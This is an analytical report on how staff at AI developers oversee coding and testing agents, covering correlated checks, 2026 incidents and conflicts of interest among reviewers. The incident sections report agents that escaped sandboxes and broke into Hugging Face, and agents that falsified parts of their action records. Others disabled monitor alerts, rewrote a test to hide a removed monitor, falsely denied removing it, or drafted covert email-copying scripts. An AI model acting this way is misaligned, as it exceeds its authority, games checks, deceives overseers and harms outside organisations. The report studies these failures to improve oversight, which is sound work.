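The values 0.21 and 0.39 come from experiments with AI judges, models that grade answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

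A correlation of 0.5 is therefore possible but on the high side for two AI checks. The correlation may be lower between a person and an AI reviewer if the person hasn't read the AI's opinion first. The degree of correlation matters more as a developer adds layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which layered safeguards have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if they fail independently. Without that assumption, the calculation gives little reason for confidence.

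Loosened controls weaken supervision differently, by raising the share of faults that each check misses. Suppose that share rises from 30 to 40 per cent for each of two checks. If the checks are independent, the share of faults that gets past both rises from 9 to 16 per cent. If the looser checks also have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 28 per cent, about three times the original level. A developer that measured only one of the checks would see the share of faults that check catches fall by ten percentage points.

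A developer can use planted faults to find out whether two checks miss the same problems, if it records which faults each check misses and not just how many. If each check misses 30 of 100 planted faults and their misses are independent, about nine faults should get past both. If 20 get past both, the second check adds much less protection than its own score suggests. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI judges, using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and identify shared mistakes.

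### What remains unmeasured

Carlucci and colleagues explain how supervision could decay, but they don't show that it has decayed at any company. They used FRAM, which is mainly a method for studying work as people actually do it, but they had only public descriptions of how the work should be done. Hollnagel accepts this use of the method, but a policy that requires review of every change doesn't show how carefully people read the code. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to show operational records to an auditor, since only the developers know whether exceptions are accumulating. Some of the public descriptions are also out of date. Carlucci and colleagues assume that monitors read a session after it ends, but OpenAI can now interrupt some work in progress.

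The study gives no frequencies and doesn't rank the dangers, because estimates made from public documents would look more precise than they are. This is a fair reason, but developers still can't tell from the study which of the four patterns to tackle first. Other analysts could also reach different results from the same documents. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios for STPA, and another instance to group them into roughly 30 types. They also used a model to suggest candidate patterns for FRAM. They reviewed the output themselves but warn that using models may have skewed what they considered.

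They dropped two candidate patterns, one because the assumed defences made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality management. Companies were accumulating permission exceptions long before they had AI agents, so a sceptic could also call the loosened controls an ordinary management problem. But those companies didn't have one family of models writing the code, the tests and the reviews.

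The FRAM analysis also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately works against its overseers breaks this assumption, so the four patterns don't model it. The STPA scenarios, however, include some hostile behaviour, such as false feedback that makes a dangerous situation look safe. Carlucci and colleagues don't estimate how much faster supervision would fail if an agent exploited the exceptions and outdated rules that honest staff left in place.

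## What did the incidents of 2026 show about staff oversight?

Carlucci and colleagues had no record of what a developer's staff had seen or done, but in 2026 developers began to publish such records. Most came from OpenAI, which described several occasions when its agents went beyond what staff had authorised. Some of these accounts are detailed enough for readers to follow what the staff did as well as what the agents did.

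### A popular model that staff withdrew

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its limited internal use of an unreleased model built for long tasks. The company had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but according to Transformer, the model got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Staff logged this and other misbehaviour, took the model down, and returned it to internal use after improving its safeguards.

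The staff responded well to these failures. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon pointed out that the company had withdrawn a well-loved system even though this slowed its own research somewhat. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi also praised the decision but thought OpenAI had failed to grasp how serious the situation was.

The public learned of the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it was made, so the post dates from 11 May or earlier. OpenAI had therefore already seen one model get out to the internet when its staff noticed other agents doing the same later in May.

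### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July began with an authorised test of hacking ability. OpenAI's staff switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. They relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck began exchanging notes on an unauthorised message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

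The technical report also contains most of what is public about the staff's side:

| Date | What the agents did | What staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team noticed unauthorised access and message-board activity |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found the board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
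| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared software service that they had already taken control of | Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | No response recorded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response recorded |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
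| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led staff to the connection. They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the security tool worked and the responders identified the source of the activity. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. A plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so agents attacking the wrong target can look much like agents running the test as intended.

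The staff who knew about the message board were apparently not the ones who could have acted on it. In July the responders closed the security holes they had found and restarted the tests within two days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and June.

The amount of activity made oversight harder. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* (2026) relays Reuters' findings that OpenAI often ran many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and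 collaboration*, 2026). At ten seconds per item, one person would need more than 190 hours to look through them, or nearly five working weeks.

But nobody needed to read them all, because the agents hid little from people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and about 700 joined it anyway. When the agents planned deception, they targeted the software that scored the test. Agents with impossible tasks asked one another for help, although a member of staff could have withdrawn the task.

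In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had successfully falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate log, but anyone who supervises by reading transcripts would then need to know which version they are reading.

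Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. After OpenAI made the connection, it still needed several days to shut everything down. Staff stopped the active tests on 20 July and had shut down all known work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but they found another version still in use on 29 July. By then the agents had also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that these included credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

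OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* goes further, arguing that the warning signs during training were "not that hidden" and that the monitoring OpenAI already used for its products would have caught the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate OpenAI's response, so they can't determine what the staff should have done.

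As part of its planned reforms, OpenAI is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause or end the work. It is also building software to end a test if the people it pages don't answer promptly. On 27 June somebody did respond, but judged that the test could continue, so this software would not have helped. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause any activity they can't quickly clear is a better remedy for that mistake.

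### A replay and a live catch

OpenAI later ran the records of the attack through its newer monitors. Business Today reports that in this rerun, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had already claimed in its August technical report that the monitors it was using at that time would have given more than a day's warning.

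This is good evidence that the monitors can recognise this kind of attack. It is weaker evidence that they would recognise the next one, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying what these agents had done. A replay also can't show how the agents would have behaved if staff had started to intervene, or whether a busy responder would have picked out this alert from the others.

A bigger weakness is that the replay ends when the alert goes out. OpenAI already had an alert on 27 June, and its staff decided not to stop the test. The replay does not show whether the person on call would have decided differently this time.

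The 30-hour figure also depends on which escape OpenAI counted from. According to its technical report, the agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the first intrusion at Hugging Face came early on 11 July. An alert half an hour after the agents got back online would have come about 76 hours before the intrusion, so OpenAI was probably counting from a later escape, on 9 or 10 July.

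In a real incident in September, a network misconfiguration let a model in training reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The Press Trust of India, reporting that month on what appears to be the same incident, said OpenAI stopped the run.

This is stronger evidence than the replay because it tested the person as well as the software. But it is only one case, and it occurred in frontier training, where OpenAI pages staff at any hour. The next two incidents happened during ordinary coding, where OpenAI apparently doesn't page staff at any hour.

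### Two coding jobs in October

On 3 October, a researcher at OpenAI asked an agent to turn employee feedback from Slack into test tasks. To keep the material from leaking, the researcher told the agent not to send messages. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

After the agent had processed 82 messages, the monitor requested a check but couldn't save its reasons to a database, and the job stopped. The researcher told the agent to save the reasons elsewhere and rerun the job. The agent delegated this to a second agent, which initially planned to keep the monitor's alerts. The first agent then decided that the ban on messages also covered alerts and told the second to turn them off. The monitor kept running and storing its findings, but its alerts no longer reached the security team.

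Both of the researcher's instructions were sensible. The researcher could have prevented the mistake only by foreseeing that an agent might treat a safety alert as a Slack message, or by following the exchange between the two agents, and few people who delegate a repair are likely to do either.

On 6 October a different agent was assigned to migrate a program, using existing code as a template. Another agent had warned it not to disable monitoring, even temporarily. The main agent delegated the work to a subagent, which removed the monitoring to match the code it was copying. The subagent also rewrote a test that checked for the monitor so that it checked for the monitor's absence instead. The main agent knew the monitoring was missing but did not mention this in its report on the finished job.

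When the programmer asked about this, the agent replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI classes the answer as false. It might be defensible on a very narrow reading of "enabled", but the programmer wanted to know whether the monitor was still there.

The programmer had asked the right question, but the agent was an unreliable source for the answer. The passing test was also unreliable because the subagent had rewritten it. A second person could have seen the deletion by comparing the old and new code, if they knew the program needed a monitor.

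OpenAI detected both problems on the day they occurred, though Mynavi News doesn't mention whether a person or a monitor found them. Neither reached the top severity level, so no automatic stop followed. OpenAI has since changed the automatic reviewer that its staff must use for internal Codex work to make it stop attempts to disable monitoring. The company is also building a system that ends any job that lacks the required monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reported that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

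OpenAI doesn't know why its agents weakened its internal monitoring system. The agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* adds that OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. If that is why the agents acted, clearer instructions would help much less than if they were merely overzealous.

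Another case became public on 18 November. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an OpenAI agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. An overseer who looked only at an agent's completed actions would have missed this, because the evidence was in unused code.

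### What Anthropic's staff believed about their tests

Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained access to real organisations. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, configuration errors had left routes to the internet open in some of the year's incidents, while the models had been told they were working in simulations.

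This problem differs from an agent ignoring an instruction. If the staff and the model both wrongly think a target is simulated, a reviewer can read the whole transcript and see nothing wrong, so someone has to check the network itself. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and the evaluations dated back to April. Anthropic sampled this traffic sparsely, which helps explain the gap of several months.

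Anthropic also needed an outside tip to discover the contractors' misuse of its models, but its staff have caught at least one serious mistake of their own. According to thezvi, an Anthropic risk report describes rewinding the training of Mythos because of a bad alignment error. Rewinding training is expensive and requires someone with the authority to discard finished work.

### Who noticed first, and what went wrong?

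The cases differ in who raised the alarm and in what kept staff from preventing the problem.

| Case | Who or what noticed first | Main weakness in oversight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-task model | OpenAI, during limited internal use | Permission: the model could reach more than staff intended |
| Warnings before the Hugging Face attack | An internal team in May, a security tool in June | Authority: staff who knew of the problem didn't stop the tests |
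| The Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | Attention and delay: OpenAI took until 20 July to connect it with its own agents |
| OpenAI's September training run | A monitor | Permission: a misconfigured network. The response was fast |
| OpenAI's October coding jobs | OpenAI, the same day | Permission: agents read ordinary instructions too broadly |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Anthropic, afterwards | Permission and delay |
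| Anthropic's contractor platforms | An outside informant | Attention: nobody noticed that the filters were off |

The most common weakness in these incidents was the agents' permissions. Staff can deal with much of this before an agent starts by checking what it can actually reach and making sure it can't change the monitor. The attack on Hugging Face did the most damage, though, and by late June a lack of information was no longer its main cause. A faster monitor would have shortened the delay in July, but might have made no difference to staff who had decided that an alert didn't require them to stop.

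These counts can't be turned into rates, because developers choose most of what becomes public. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, including two that it rated as critical but didn't discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

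On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. The lawsuit refers to at least 80 incidents and alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, most of which had not become public, according to Inc. Russia. It also alleges that OpenAI overlooked earlier warnings about escaping agents, as Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide risk. The published cases leave out every failure that nobody noticed, so they probably make detection look better than it is. A developer that publishes nothing may have had as many incidents as OpenAI.

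The published cases also concern agents far more than employees. One exception is the case of an OpenAI engineer arrested in October. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room for executives. Court documents allege that he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff concerns about overly broad access to internal documents had reached OpenAI's executives and board. OpenAI responded that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. One of Reuters' sources said the company has moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work since August.

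## Can researchers impartially oversee the agents that speed up their own work?

Stopping a test or an agent delays somebody's work, and at an AI developer the person who decides whether to stop it is often one of the people who would be delayed, or a colleague of theirs. This conflict of interest may not explain why on-call staff let OpenAI's hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June; they may simply have misjudged what they saw.

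Researchers who oversee the agents that speed up their own work have a conflict of interest. In a 2009 report on medicine, the US Institute of Medicine defined the term as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or reputation, will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. Because the definition concerns circumstances rather than conduct, a researcher who reviews her own agent's work has a conflict of interest even if all her decisions are right, and pointing this out doesn't accuse her of wrongdoing.

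### Where the conflict arises

The engineer whose agent is speeding up the data filter may want it ready for a training run that starts on Monday. Her colleagues will notice if the filter is fast, but not if she spends an afternoon reading the agent's code and finds nothing wrong. If she finds the relaxed test, she has to redo the work and may lose most of the improvement she has already told her manager about.

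The colleague who reviews her pull request has less at stake in the filter, but he may be on the same team, with the same launch date, and he will need her to approve one of his own changes tomorrow.

Managers who decide whether to withdraw a model from internal use have to consider the company's race with its competitors. The more useful agents become, the more a pause slows the company's work. A week without Claude would have set back Anthropic's research much more in August than in February, because Claude was leading a far larger share of it by then.

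Many employees also own shares, or will receive them if they stay. A successful launch could raise the value of those shares and a disaster could wipe it out, so they give employees a reason to be careful as well as a reason to launch. Shares probably matter most for executives' decisions about whole models, because one pull request rarely affects a company's value.

### What a review is worth, and to whom

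Suppose a careful review takes one hour and would certainly reveal any serious fault. The probability of such a fault is 1 in 1,000. If it gets through, the reviewer will lose 100 hours repairing the damage, and everyone affected, including the reviewer, will lose 100,000 hours between them. The expected saving is the probability multiplied by the loss:

- **For the reviewer:** 1/1,000 × 100 = 0.1 hours, or six minutes
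- **For everyone together:** 1/1,000 × 100,000 = 100 hours

The reviewer spends an hour to save herself six minutes on average, so she should skip the review if she considers only her own time. But that hour brings a net gain of 99 hours for everyone combined.

An hour of review saves the reviewer more time than it takes only if the chance of a fault is above 1 in 100, but it is worthwhile for everyone together if the chance is above 1 in 100,000. Between those two values, her private interest conflicts with the common interest. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of 50 changes, she has a selfish reason to check, because each hour of review saves her two hours on average. Once the agent improves to 1 in 1,000, she no longer has that reason, although the review is still well worth doing for everyone together.

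Owning shares barely changes the result. If she owns one hundred-thousandth of the company and the company bears the entire loss, her stake adds one hour to the 100 hours she already stands to lose. A penalty for missed faults would have to raise her loss to 1,000 hours, about half a working year, before the review was worth her time. A penalty that severe would also give her a strong reason to hide any fault she discovered later.

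It would be more practical to make checking faster. Suppose an AI reviewer takes only three minutes of her time and catches 70 per cent of serious faults. It saves her slightly more than four minutes on average, so even a selfish engineer would use it. The company could also pay people to review, so that an hour spent reviewing no longer delays their own projects.

Most engineers care about more than their own time, and many would do the review anyway. But research on auditors suggests that good intentions only partly protect against bias.

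### What biased auditors believed

In the United States, companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) argues that corruption explains only a small part of the harm this does, and that most of it comes from "moral seduction", in which auditors gradually come to see the accounts as the client does without realising that their judgement has shifted.

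*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students read identical information about a company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors gave a public estimate of the company's value and then a private one, with a reward if the private estimate was close to that of impartial experts. Even in private, the sellers' auditors valued the company about 30 per cent higher than the buyers' auditors did, which suggests that the auditors believed their own biased estimates.

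In the other experiment, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half imagined that a company doing business with it had hired them. Those who imagined working for the audited company were on average 30 per cent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. The experiment involved no real clients, fees or careers, so real relationships may have a stronger effect.

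An earlier experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) suggests how to reduce the bias. Pairs of participants took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a road accident and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by about $18,600 when participants learned their side before reading the evidence, and by about $6,900 when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how people read the evidence.

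In an experiment by Ronald King (2002), however, students played auditors and managers, and the bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to follow the group's norms. A company whose engineers respect a colleague for blocking a bad change might therefore do considerably better than the first experiments imply.

These findings apply best to decisions that are open to interpretation. A reviewer checking whether an agent deleted a test has little to interpret. Her stake in the project may affect how long she looks, but it can't easily change what she sees. An alert responder deciding whether suspicious activity is just part of a hacking test has much more to interpret, as does a manager deciding whether 24 hours of alignment testing is enough. Bias is likely to be strongest in such decisions, which often have the most serious consequences.

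### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying their own company's new aircraft. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they certified an aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that, years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test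 and didn't tell the agency.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the FAA representatives who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences if they reported it. The survey did not measure how many faults they let through. A separate committee, appointed by the US transportation secretary, concluded in January 2020 that delegating certification was effective and worth keeping, mainly because manufacturers' engineers know things that the FAA's do not.

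Congress changed the law at the end of 2020, after two crashes, to protect these employees from interference. An FAA expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had helped, but that managers could still retaliate against the employees who certified the company's aircraft, through their salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn.

The reason for delegation is much the same at AI developers, since outsiders have trouble matching the staff's knowledge. Launch dates also create similar pressure. But Boeing's certifiers had a formal duty to a regulator, while a code reviewer at an AI company normally answers only to the company. Certification also happens mostly before an aircraft enters service, whereas engineers approve agents' work every day. Each approval has much less at stake, and engineers have less reason to pause over it.

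The certifiers' problem also differed from the auditors'. Someone who feels undue pressure knows something is wrong and may need protection to speak up. An auditor who has come to share the client's view sees nothing to report, so a protected channel wouldn't help. The only way to reduce this bias is to have someone with less at stake make the decision or check it.

### Is there evidence from AI developers?

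No published study appears to have tested whether staff at an AI developer judge agents' work more leniently when they benefit from it. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question, because the public accounts rarely explain why staff made their decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Even if a court accepted this disputed claim, that wouldn't show that any particular reviewer was biased.

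A developer that already plants faults to test its reviewers could, with fairly little extra effort, test whether a stake in the work affects oversight. It could randomly assign each faulty change either to someone whose project depends on it or to an equally skilled person with no stake, then compare how many faults each group catches. It could also show recorded alerts to people with and without a stake in the work and ask whether they would have stopped it.

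The bias might be small, because the researchers who use agents every day know them best and are often the first to suffer from a bad result. For example, a training run on corrupted data ruins the experiment of the person who launched it. In the worked example, the reviewer already bears 100 hours of the loss. A researcher who loses months of work to a hidden fault has a much stronger reason to check. The conflict is therefore weakest where mistakes quickly harm the person who made them, and stronger where the damage appears months later in another team's model.

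Developers have also made sacrifices for safety, such as when OpenAI withdrew its popular long-task model and Anthropic rolled back the training of Mythos.

In an open letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace AI development, even though pacing could slow their own work and reduce the value of their shares. That so many signed is strong evidence against the view that staff care only about speed. It is weaker evidence about how they review, because an engineer can sincerely want slower development and still want her own pull request merged quickly. The letter also doesn't show the views of employees who didn't sign.

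### Giving the decision to someone else

The simplest remedy is separation of duties, which requires a second person to approve the agent's work. This removes the reviewer's stake in approving the change. In the worked example, though, she may have even less reason to look carefully, because she still spends the hour on review and the fault may not affect her if the project isn't hers. For separation to work, the company has to treat review as part of her job and give her time for it.

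If the lawsuit experiment is a guide, the order also matters, so a second reviewer should probably look at the code and form an opinion before the engineer explains why the change is urgent.

A safety team with the power to stop work is a stronger safeguard, because its members don't have to finish the project. This only works if they can stop work without the project managers' approval and those managers have no say over their pay. The team may then be biased toward caution instead. If the company blames it for every missed fault but never for a delay, it will spend an hour checking for faults so unlikely that the check saves only a few minutes on average. A company can limit this by recording how much delay the stops caused and how often they were justified.

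Members of a safety team still depend on their employer. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may become more cautious about raising problems with outsiders, and legal protection for whistleblowers helps only if employees trust it.

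Disputes between a safety team and a product team eventually reach the board. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained 20 concessions. The one that the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers most important legally requires directors to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' interests, in safety and security decisions. This rule doesn't help an on-call engineer who has to make an immediate decision, and directors can apply it only to problems that someone tells them about.

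Rotating reviewers between teams is meant to stop them growing too close to a project. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory rotation of audit partners in China and found that auditors required more corrections to the accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor was about to look at the same accounts. At an AI developer, a reviewer who moves every few months would lose some knowledge of how a team's agents usually go wrong, so it may be better to rotate one of two reviewers at a time.

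### Internal audit

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board rather than the managers it checks. Most large listed companies have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside assurance yet covered AI developers' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

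They divide possible audits into three levels. Audits of a model examine its behaviour, including whether tests of dangerous capabilities are valid. They give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce experts, can hold up releases and produce results that go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems check things like access controls, logging and incident response, and their results stay valid for longer. Audits of governance examine who can make which decisions, how staff escalate a problem and who can override a safeguard. These are the cheapest, and their results stay valid the longest.

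The governance audit looks the most useful for dealing with conflicts of interest. An auditor could take every alert from the past quarter that staff decided not to act on, find out who made each decision, and check whether a stop would have set back that person's own work. She could do this without understanding every line of code, but she would need someone technical to judge whether the decisions were reasonable. This is one reason Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The executive can see the most sensitive material and share as much of it as the specialists need.

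Internal auditors also have conflicts of interest, because the company pays them and may give them shares. Gomez and colleagues accept that an internal audit department raises more doubts about independence than an outside firm does, while an outside firm creates more risk of leaks. They cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who worried about keeping auditors independent in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. Reporting to the board protects auditors less if the founder dominates the board. An annual audit would also be far too slow to stop a particular agent, although it could show that the people responsible for stopping agents rarely do so.

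### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit such evaluators. In principle, embedded evaluators have an employee's knowledge but no stake in the launch date, though how far this holds depends on the terms of the arrangement.

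Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 18 September, with the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", including conversations with staff, and expects them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that the industry has no standards yet for evaluators' access, reporting or funding.

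OpenAI had already tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring of internal agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI escorted both evaluators on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The evaluators found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

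On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded work. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training.

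METR's arrangement at Anthropic, announced in October, is a useful comparison because its terms are the most generous so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI's November agreements | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Announced as comparable to an employee's | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, for three weeks | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the assessor | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
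| **Funding** | Anthropic pays | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment |
| **Redaction** | No industry standard when announced | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had | Apollo's terms allow redaction of confidential material, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute a redaction in public |
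| **Right to publish** | More limited than METR's | A broad summary. The 61-page report stays internal | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models | Anthropic has no veto over findings |

An evaluator checking for conflicts of interest has to see how staff reach decisions, and OpenAI's November agreements seem poorly suited to that. thezvi notes that the assessors can't read Slack and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of an assessor's team and chooses which employees they meet. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these points largely come from the published terms.

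Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and mistakes. But if an employee told Apollo that she felt pressure to approve a model, Apollo could hardly establish that from training data, so the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

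Altman's critics, including the three dismissed researchers, say that these terms fall short of his promise. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says the assessors helped to develop the procedures. Both can be right, and it is not yet clear whether later terms will widen the access. Anthropic promised Accenture employee-like access in September, but in October it said that its partners other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

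Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which creates the same conflict of interest that auditors have. Accenture also sells Claude to its clients. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but Faculty, the part that would do the assessing, is much smaller.

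Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also wants funding to come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

A field experiment in India supports that idea. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show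 how much pooled funding achieves without random assignment. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model's intentions.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers have given it access and free use of their models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's reliance on developers for access may matter more than its funding or those ties, because a developer that dislikes its conclusions can choose another evaluator next year, much as a company can replace its auditor.

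METR's rights over redaction and publication have improved quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In the summer pilot, METR couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. At Anthropic, METR can state that a redaction exists and whether a conclusion depends on the redacted material.

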